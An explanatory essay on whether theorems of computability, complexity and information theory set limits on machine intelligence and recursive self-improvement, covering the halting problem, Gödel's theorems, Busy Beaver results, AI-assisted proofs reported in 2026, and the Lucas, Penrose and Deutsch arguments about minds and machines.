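# Do computability, complexity and information theory limit how far intelligence and self-improvement can go?

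## What would it mean for mathematics to limit intelligence?

Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can solve certain problems, that solving certain others would take more time than any computer will ever have, and that no method of reasoning can get more information out of data than the data contain. Some people think these results show that a machine far more intelligent than any human is impossible, or that a machine could not keep improving itself for long. Others accept all the theorems but argue that the limits are too far above human ability to matter. Most of the mathematics is beyond dispute, but the word "intelligence" does not appear in any of the theorems, and people disagree about how the theorems apply to it.

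A mathematical limit on intelligence would have to stop a process described by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Superintelligence now usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, and recursive self-improvement usually means a process in which a system improves the means by which it, or its successor,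 improves further.

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the reasoning as premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The most important is the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers saw three ways it might fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, returns may diminish so that each generation gains less than the one before, or intelligence may correlate poorly with design skill. A theorem could plausibly establish an upper limit and might bear on diminishing returns, but the link between intelligence and design skill seems to be an empirical question.

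For decades the argument concerned hypothetical machines. When Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the subject in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. Parts of the self-improvement loop now exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them from 2026. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, where a system gets better against a fixed outside standard such as a test suite. Good's intelligence explosion would need more open-ended self-improvement.

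Many people suspect that some theorem must rule out a self-improving mind. The online essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* discusses one form of this suspicion, which is that perhaps a law forbids such a mind just as thermodynamics forbids a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy listed many candidates for such a law, including unsolvable problems, the presumed difficulty of a large class of search problems, several theorems about programs that reason about programs, and the physical limits of hardware. These candidates are of very different kinds, and an argument that works for one kind usually fails for another.

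### What no program can solve

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact steps that anyone can follow without using judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise by describing an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The device is inefficient, but with enough time it can carry out any computation that a laptop or a data centre can. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it, much as one phone can run many different apps.

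According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following rules. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following rules" is an informal notion. The evidence for it is that every serious attempt to define computation has arrived at the same set of solvable problems. Under a stronger version, no physical device could compute more than a Turing machine can. This is a claim about physics, and some philosophers deny that it holds for brains.

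A problem is computable if one program solves it for every input and always stops, and uncomputable if no program does. For example, an app store might want a checker that takes any app and correctly reports, in finite time, whether the app will ever freeze permanently. If phones had unlimited memory, as Turing machines do, this problem would be uncomputable, so no such checker could exist.

The impossibility applies to the infinite family of apps as a whole, and doesn't imply that any instance, meaning one particular app, must defeat every checker. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that a checker is possible if it may also answer "don't know", and that engineers can keep shrinking the set of apps for which it gives that answer.

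Ordinary computers are universal, so with enough memory and time, a laptop can compute everything that the largest data centre can. They all have the same limit of computability, whatever programs they run, so computability theory does not measure the difference between a brilliant program and a stupid one.

### What a budget of time and memory can solve

A delivery driver has a list of addresses and wants the shortest round trip. One algorithm is to measure every possible route and keep the shortest. With 10 addresses there are 181,440 round trips, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 20 addresses, a computer that measures a billion routes per second needs almost two years, and with 30 it needs about 140 trillion years. The problem is computable, but this method is useless for long lists. Complexity limits concern what can be solved with a given amount of time and memory.

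Computer scientists describe an algorithm's running time by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If the steps grow as n², doubling the input multiplies the work by four. If they grow as 2ⁿ, adding a single item doubles the work. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one is hard. (Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a round trip shorter than 100 kilometres exists. A program can check a proposed route by adding up its length.) Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the most famous open question in computer science, and most experts believe the answer is no. Finding the shortest round trip is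 NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The 140 trillion years is the time one method would take, not the least time the problem requires. Since 1962 mathematicians have known a faster method, which builds long routes out of the best short ones and needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps per second it handles 30 addresses in about 16 minutes, though in its plain form it has to store some 30 billion intermediate results. At 60 addresses it would need about 130,000 years. The better method can handle many more addresses, but it too becomes impractical as the number grows. Showing that no method could do better would require a lower bound, a proof that every possible method must use at least a stated amount of time or memory. Strong lower bounds are rare, and nobody has proved one that rules out a fast method for the round trip.

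Growth rates can also mislead about practice. Yampolskiy notes that the standard notation for them omits constant factors that can determine which of two programs is faster on inputs of realistic size.

### What given data can reveal

Limits of information concern what any reasoner can learn from a fixed body of data. If a bathroom scale rounds to the nearest kilogram and shows 70, the person standing on it may weigh 69.6 or 70.3. Neither a faster computer nor a better algorithm could determine which from the display alone, but a more precise scale could.

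Information is measured in bits. In the same 1965 paper, Good gave the measure for a single statement. If someone assigns a statement the probability p before learning that it is true, the statement carries −log₂ p bits of information for that person. Learning that a fair coin landed heads provides 1 bit, and learning that something with a one-in-eight chance happened provides 3. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is the average of this quantity over all possible outcomes, and it measures how uncertain someone is about which will occur. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

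Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a letter is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, four on the left and four on the right, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty about its location. A reliable witness reveals only which side it is on. This testimony provides 1 bit of mutual information, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty, so even the best possible detective will choose the correct drawer on the first try only one time in four. If the witness is correct only nine times in ten, the testimony provides about 0.53 bits, and the best detective succeeds less often.

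All these figures depend on a prior, which is what the reasoner assumes about the world before seeing the data. A detective who knows that the owner favours the top drawers starts with less than 3 bits of uncertainty. Good insisted, when few statisticians agreed with him, that every sound practical inference uses prior probabilities as well as evidence. The limits set by information theory therefore depend on both the data and the prior, and a reasoner with more background knowledge can conclude more from the same testimony.

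Kolmogorov complexity applies a similar idea to single objects, without using probabilities. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros and the first million digits of π both have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print either one. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The idea matters for learning, since finding a short program that produces a mass of data amounts to finding the pattern in it. Some writers call this algorithmic complexity, which causes confusion. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* uses that phrase for running time, whereas Yampolskiy uses it for program length when he reports Matt Mahoney's result that a self-rewriting program gains very little complexity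 over many rounds. The two measures can change separately, so a program can become enormously faster while gaining almost nothing in length.

### Three claims about a ceiling

People who say that mathematics limits intelligence may mean that a ceiling exists, that the ceiling is close to human ability, or that the ceiling makes improvement slow. An argument against an intelligence explosion needs at least one of the last two claims, which are stronger, but theorems mostly support the first.

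A guessing game shows the difference between having a limit and being close to it. Someone picks a whole number from one to a million, and a player has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Nineteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 numbers, so no player, however intelligent, can guarantee success in nineteen questions. Twenty answers can distinguish 1,048,576, and a player who halves the remaining range each time always succeeds in twenty. That player has no room left to improve. A player who asks "Is it one?", "Is it two?" and so on faces the same limit, but she needs about 500,000 questions on average, roughly 25,000 times the minimum, so she has a great deal of room to improve.

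The counting argument doesn't determine how quickly she reaches the limit. She will reach it in her next game if she thinks of halving, but she will need half a million games if she only ever learns to save one question per game.

Progress can also be slow without a ceiling. A quantity that grows with the logarithm of effort eventually passes every fixed level, but each further step takes twice as much effort as the last. Gains can also shrink towards zero for reasons unrelated to computability, complexity or information. Chalmers supposes that a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded for ever, those gains would total only about 21%. Engineering would then impose a ceiling close to human ability.

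One page of Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) contains two different claims about how intelligence might be limited. Good allowed that machines might turn out to be good only for retrieving information and for work that gifted people would consider uninspired. This possible "ceiling", as he called it, would lie just below the best humans, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor's note beneath his text added that some scientific problems, such as those of psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The note is about speed on particular problems, so it would hold even if Good was right that there is no such ceiling.

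How close a ceiling is also depends on the task. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, for which a computer search has found perfect play, so no player, however intelligent, can do better. This implies nothing about medicine or chip design. For intelligence in general, Chalmers considers the possibility that humans happen to be at or near the limit. He sees little reason in advance to believe it, though he does not rule it out. He also cautions that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. How close a ceiling seems depends on the scale too, since a rise from 99% to 99.9% correct is less than one percentage point but cuts errors tenfold.

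Recent theoretical work tends to assert that a ceiling exists without making the stronger claims. For instance, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that computational constraints bound recursive self-improvement but do not preclude it. A self-improving system can approach the best possible performance but never reach it. This kind of result leaves open how high that performance is and how long the approach takes.

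### From theorems to intelligence

Intelligence here means success at solving problems and reaching goals across many environments. Researchers have also developed formal measures of this. The definition leaves aside consciousness and understanding, and it does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that Good's argument can apply to any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, as long as the capacities people care about, such as doing science, increase with it.

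The theorems of computability, complexity and information theory are about programs, steps, memory, probabilities and bits, not intelligence. Every argument from one of these theorems to a limit on intelligence therefore needs a premise that connects the two, and that premise is usually the weakest part of the argument.

Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, some problems will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. This assumes that once a problem is known to be hard, cleverness can't help any further. The delivery driver's problem is a counterexample. A better method cut the time to solve it for 30 addresses from 140 trillion years to a quarter of an hour on the same computer, and this holds whether or not P equals NP.

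Yampolskiy also sketches a short proof that no program can deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program that is not capable of solving some problem rewrites its own code, and the new version solves the problem. The rewriting was then part of how the original program solved it, so the original was capable of solving it, which contradicts the supposition. The logic is sound if "capable" covers anything a program would eventually do if left to run, but in that sense a six-year-old who will one day study calculus can already do calculus. A program that takes a year to solve a problem today and a minute after rewriting itself has become better at reaching goals, and the proof does not rule out that kind of improvement. The proof also does not apply to programs that take in new data along the way.

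*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure that always finishes can correctly judge, for every proposed change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. Such a procedure does exist when the evaluation is bounded and the list of proposals is finite. The theorem implies a limit on intelligence only if a system must be able to judge every possible change in order to improve. Evolution is evidence against this. As *What are the limits of superintelligence?* observes, it got from apes to humans with no intelligence at all, let alone a procedure for certifying changes. It also took millions of years, so it is better evidence about whether improvement is possible than about how fast it can happen.

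## Which problems can no program solve, and does that hold intelligence back?

An app store checker that could always tell whether an app will freeze would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program, run on any given input, eventually stops ("halts") or runs forever. Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can do this. The proof takes a few lines, and variations on it lead to theorems about mathematical proof, data compression and judging programs.

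### Turing's proof

The proof supposes that a perfect checker exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose a program, Check, takes the text of any program together with any input. It always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so one program can take another program's text as its input. It can even take its own, just as a text editor can open the file that contains its own code.
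3. Anyone who has Check can write a second program, Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary uses Check to find out what P does when P's own text is its input. If Check outputs "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Check outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Contrary halts, Check must have output "runs forever". If Contrary runs forever, Check must have output "halts". Check is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

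The argument doesn't depend on how Check works, so it applies to both a crude script and a superintelligence, provided the superintelligence is a program.

A checker can be cautious, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. If Contrary is built from a cautious checker, any answer the checker gave about Contrary would be wrong, so the checker never answers and Contrary waits forever. People who trust the checker can therefore work out that Contrary runs forever, which the checker cannot establish. (The physicist Roger Penrose based a famous argument about human minds on the corresponding step in Gödel's theorem.) People can add this answer to the checker, but the improved checker will have a gap of its own, which they can find and fill in the same way. So there is no best cautious checker, whereas the guessing game has a best strategy.

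### A program for each case, but none for all

Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. But no individual case defeats every checker. For any one program and input, one trivial checker prints "halts" and stops, another prints "runs forever" and stops, and one of the two is correct. For any finite list of cases, however long, some program contains all the correct answers as a table.

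It is fair to object that nobody need know which of the two trivial programs is right. Their existence shows only that undecidability, meaning the uncomputability of a yes-or-no problem, never applies to a single question. People usually want a reason to believe one of the answers, such as a proof, and Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* says that one obstacle to self-improving software is that some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence. This is true if a "problem" is an infinite family of cases that one program must handle. In ordinary speech, a problem is usually a single question, such as whether this app will freeze or whether this conjecture is true. The argument that machines cannot make progress on a problem because it is undecidable switches from the technical meaning to the ordinary one. Undecidability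 does not rule out progress, because a machine could settle more cases every year forever without settling all of them.

### Judging what programs do

The mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

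Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program doubles every number it receives. To find out whether a program P halts on some input, they could write a new program that first runs P on that input, discards the result, and then reads a number and doubles it. The new program doubles every number it receives if P halts, and never doubles anything if P runs forever. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Much the same argument works for any other property of this kind.

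Yampolskiy takes Rice's theorem to mean that no one can test whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent, and he argues that a system searching through possible designs for its successor would need such a test. He concedes that programs written for a specific goal avoid the difficulty. He could concede more, because Rice's theorem applies only to what programs compute given unlimited time. We can easily find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that long, or whether it scores above 90% on an exam within an hour by giving it the exam. If intelligence includes solving problems in a reasonable time, as it does in ordinary use, Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from measuring it on a finite set of tests. The theorem would prevent a guarantee about a program's behaviour on every possible input, which matters more for proving that a successor is safe than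 for noticing that it is better.

### What a set of axioms cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a program to check whether a proof is valid. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. In its modern form, it states that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is some statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

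A slightly weaker version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for systems that prove only true statements, follows quickly from Turing's theorem. Suppose such a system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it runs forever. Then a computer could solve the halting problem by generating every possible proof, shortest first, until it found one that settled whether the given program halts. Since no computer can solve the halting problem, the system must leave some programs unsettled. Those programs all run forever, because if a program halts, a record of its run is a proof that it does.

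Every system of axioms fails to prove some truth, but a stronger system can prove that truth and will miss others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Busy Beaver Updates* that Turing's theorem rules out a systematic method for finding proofs that programs run forever, while Gödel's implies that within any fixed set of axioms some of those proofs do not exist.

Gregory Chaitin later proved an incompleteness theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. For each consistent formal system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity above L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

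To see why, imagine a program that generates all the system's proofs one after another until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, then prints that string. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 15 to write the number 20,000. If it ever finished, a program of about 10,015 bits would have printed a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. So the search never finishes, which means the system contains no such proof. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above 20,000 bits, but the system cannot prove that its complexity is above 20,000. The system can also prove the exact complexity of only finitely many strings.

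### The Busy Beaver

In 1962 Tibor Radó invented a game that breaks the halting problem into cases of increasing size. In this game, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt.

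The first three values of S are 1, 6 and 21. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" for the time being. Twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. In 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic position, proved that it is.

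*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collaboration found that value. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but careful enumeration reduced the number that needed analysis to 181,385,789. The collaborators then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle the halting question for a large family of machines. One technique decided more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that a simpler test for loops had not caught. No decider worked on the last thirteen machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The whole argument was verified with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Blanchard and colleagues point out that there is no universal decider, because the halting problem is undecidable, and that the skill lies in inventing new ones.

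The six-state Busy Beaver value remains unknown. The best lower bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* dates from June 2025 and is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of a tower of about eight tens is the number of tens in a second tower, whose value is the number of tens in a third. The record-holding machine runs for more steps than the value of the third tower before it halts. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that the universe has too few atoms to write out the digits of the six-state value.

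Besides long runs, researchers face notoriously hard mathematical questions. Whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, for example, depends on a question that resembles the Collatz problem. The Collatz problem is whether repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, always leads to 1. A probabilistic argument suggests that Antihydra never halts, but nobody had a proof by late 2026. On 30 October 2026, the collaboration's list contained 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. According to BusyBeaverWiki, AI systems had helped to settle a substantial share of the recent cases.

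We know roughly where undecidability begins to block proofs altogether. The standard axioms of set theory (ZF) are strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. A Turing machine can search through every proof in ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. ZF therefore cannot prove the Busy Beaver value for machines of that size.

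In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. It had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states, and four improvements in eleven days in October 2026 reduced that to 215. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits ChatGPT with help in finding two of the October machines and Claude with help in formalising three, and it links to files for checking the 215-state result in Rocq (formerly Coq). Since ZF can prove the five-state Busy Beaver value, the smallest number of states for which it cannot prove the value is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this number is at most 20. After seeing the new six-state bounds, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his guess.

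Anyone who believes that ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians do, can still conclude that the 215-state machine runs forever, using that belief as an assumption that goes beyond ZF.

### Mathematics as a test

Undecidability has not stopped machines from making progress in research mathematics. By late 2026 they had solved hundreds of open problems, even though no program can decide, for every statement, whether ZF proves it. Such a program could solve the halting problem by checking whether ZF proves that a given program halts.

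Undecidability doesn't rule this out, because proofs are easy to check. A program that generates every possible proof will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, and it will search forever only if no proof exists. The practical difficulty is the time this takes, so success depends on searching skillfully. Many of the new results come with code in Lean, a language whose software checks every logical step, but people still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the intended problem.

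The best-verified of the large results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the groups checked that the code states the original hypothesis and adds no assumptions, several independent programs verified the reasoning, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million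 dollars for a solution, but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize.

This proof also settled a case of the halting problem. Programmers had already built a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and people now have excellent reason to believe it never halts. That machine has more than three times as many states as the 215-state machine whose halting ZF cannot settle. Knowing that ZF cannot settle one machine of a given size therefore tells us little about whether it can settle any other particular machine at least that large.

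Experts have also closely examined two proofs in theoretical computer science. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says he believes a proof of a conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. An internal Claude model and a startup's research software produced the proof, which has a Lean certificate and already has a written explanation by four human experts. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems, also comes with Lean code. Specialists including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, have studied the proof and were still writing more readable versions in November.

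Other claims are less settled. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. On 26 October, the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve a basic search problem. It released both so that experts could begin examining them.

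On the same day, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another famous problem, that of finding a rigorous foundation for the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists chosen by the company said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is far off.

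AI began solving smaller problems earlier in the year. Paul Erdős, a prolific mathematician, left behind hundreds of open questions. In *On hope*, Aaronson (2026) discusses AI breakthroughs on them, including the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He also describes commenters who refused to accept that AI had solved it. In July the economics blog Noahpinion reported that such problems had become almost trivial for the best models and that an AI had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The blog was relaying mathematical news, so its account is weaker evidence than a Lean certificate or an expert's review.

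The verified claims are enough to refute the inference, even if several of the disputed ones turn out to be wrong. They don't contradict any of the theorems, because every problem that a system solved had a proof or a disproof. They are also little evidence of what fraction of the remaining problems have one. Some questions that mathematicians care about can't be settled by the standard axioms. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. Gödel showed that the axioms can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it.

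One system's failure to solve a problem is also poor evidence that the problem is out of reach. In October, OpenAI released a large batch of results that did not include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, though Aaronson assumes that the company's models had tried it. Within weeks, another company announced a proof.

### What the theorems do forbid

No program can examine every program, always finish, and always give the right answer about whether the examined program halts or what it computes. Engineers build useful tools by giving up one of these demands. A tool may sometimes answer "don't know", check behaviour only up to a time limit, or accept only a restricted class of programs. Coq takes the last approach and rejects any program that it cannot confirm will stop, including some that would have stopped. A superintelligence could find far more bugs than any human programmer, but it could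 not guarantee a correct verdict on every program.

A complete theory of arithmetic is also impossible. No program can list all the true statements about whole numbers without including some false ones. But a theory that covers addition and not multiplication can be complete, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929, and a program can decide every statement in it. For full arithmetic, a reasoner can keep adding axioms and proving more, but it needs reasons to trust the new axioms, and proofs from the old ones cannot always provide them.

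The third impossible task is ideal compression, finding the shortest program that reproduces any given file. A computer can approach it by running all shorter programs with ever longer time limits and keeping the shortest one that prints the file. This will eventually find the best possible result, but no general procedure can tell when it has. By Chaitin's theorem, it is usually impossible even to prove that a file cannot shrink much further. A compressor could still beat every existing one on all the files that people actually store.

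## Do humans and machines share the same ceiling?

Turing's theorem and related results are about programs, so they limit human thinking only if a program could do what human thinking does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do something no machine can. The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, argues that people can already understand anything that any mind could, so machines could surpass them only in speed and memory.

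### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presents his argument as a contest. Someone proposes a machine as a complete model of the human mind, and Lucas looks for a truth that he can recognise and the machine cannot produce.

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. The statements it can produce as true therefore correspond to what some formal system, S, can prove.
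2. If S is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement about numbers, its "Gödel sentence", that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". By Gödel's theorem, S cannot prove it.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that S cannot prove the sentence, and therefore that the sentence is true.
4. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
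5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

Engineers could add the Gödel sentence to the machine as an extra assumption, but the enlarged machine, like the improved halting checker, would fail on a new case. They could also add a rule that generates Gödel sentences endlessly. Lucas correctly replies that this rule would be part of the machine, which would still have a Gödel sentence of its own.

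Even if the argument worked, it would tell us little about superintelligence. Lucas accepts that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and he admits that the question they cannot answer is trivial. He also allows that people might one day build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own and answered Gödel's question correctly. Lucas would no longer call it a machine, but it would still be an artificial intelligence.

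### What the human has to know

The weak point is the third step. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's reasoning only shows that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), notes that the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this conditional, so a machine can prove it too. To conclude that the Gödel sentence itself is true, which the machine cannot prove, a person must also know that S is consistent.

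For a simple system, such as the axioms of arithmetic, people have good reasons to believe it is consistent. But Lucas has to outdo a machine that supposedly reproduces everything he can work out, including his reasons for trusting formal systems. If he is that machine, S describes his own reasoning, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. So Lucas needs a kind of self-knowledge that he could have only if he were not a machine, which is what he set out to prove.

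The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers had raised versions of this objection before Lucas published. Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also thinks people must assume their own consistency in order to think. Neither answer gives him the knowledge he needs, because an inconsistency might be too obscure for anyone to have noticed, and an assumption people can't avoid may still be false. Mathematicians do overlook errors for years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites an 1879 "proof" that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody found its flaw until 1890.

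The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a different objection. To construct a system's Gödel sentence, someone has to know exactly what the system is, and the program that a human brain runs, if there is one, may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Gödel's theorem then implies that either no formal system captures human ability in arithmetic, or one does and people cannot comprehend it. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020) concludes more modestly that people cannot prove their own consistency.

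### Penrose's version

Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) contains an argument much like Lucas's. His *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) adds a second one, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers more interesting than the first, although most critics ignored it. It doesn't require anyone to know which system describes them. As Penrose (1996) restates it, a mathematician reasons as follows:

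1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof that humans could in principle use. For short, "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture everything I can work out from that assumption. So F′ can prove the sentence after all.
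5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers objects to the second step. He argues that any reasoners who claim to know that their own reasoning is sound can derive a contradiction from that claim alone. The contradiction would then come from the mathematician's confidence in her own soundness, and she could still be a machine.

Penrose replies that this confidence is harmless if it covers only statements of the form "this program never halts". He imagines a reasoner that believes every true statement of this kind and no false ones, and points out that it could trust itself without contradiction. But his reasoner is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The example shows only that self-trust can be consistent, not that human mathematicians know they are sound.

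Someone can reject these arguments without believing that the mind is a computer. Feferman found that belief extremely implausible, but thought Penrose's argument added no reason to doubt it. He pointed out that mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, whereas a machine could generate every possible proof in turn until one proved the theorem. In 1995 this looked like a clear difference between people and machines. The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 did not work through every possible proof either, so the difference must now lie elsewhere, such as in whether machines understand what they prove.

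Penrose thinks that the brain uses some uncomputable physical process, perhaps in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells. Critics doubt that the quantum effects he proposes could matter in something as warm as a brain. If Penrose is right, engineers might be able to build devices that use the same process. His argument would then apply to ordinary computers but not to artificial intelligence in general.

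### Deutsch's argument

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*), Deutsch says that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch disputes the suspicion that humans could never grasp some ideas, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. He argues that if grasping such an idea took a special piece of brain, that piece would be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron.

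Patel doubts that brains are so easy to expand, and he asks why people differ so much if they are all universal. He says more than a fifth of American adults cannot reliably do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes this to culture and to what people have wanted to learn. Patel responds that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch suggests this could be caused by some unmeasured feature of how adults treat them. This is an empirical dispute about people, so a theorem about universal computers can't settle it.

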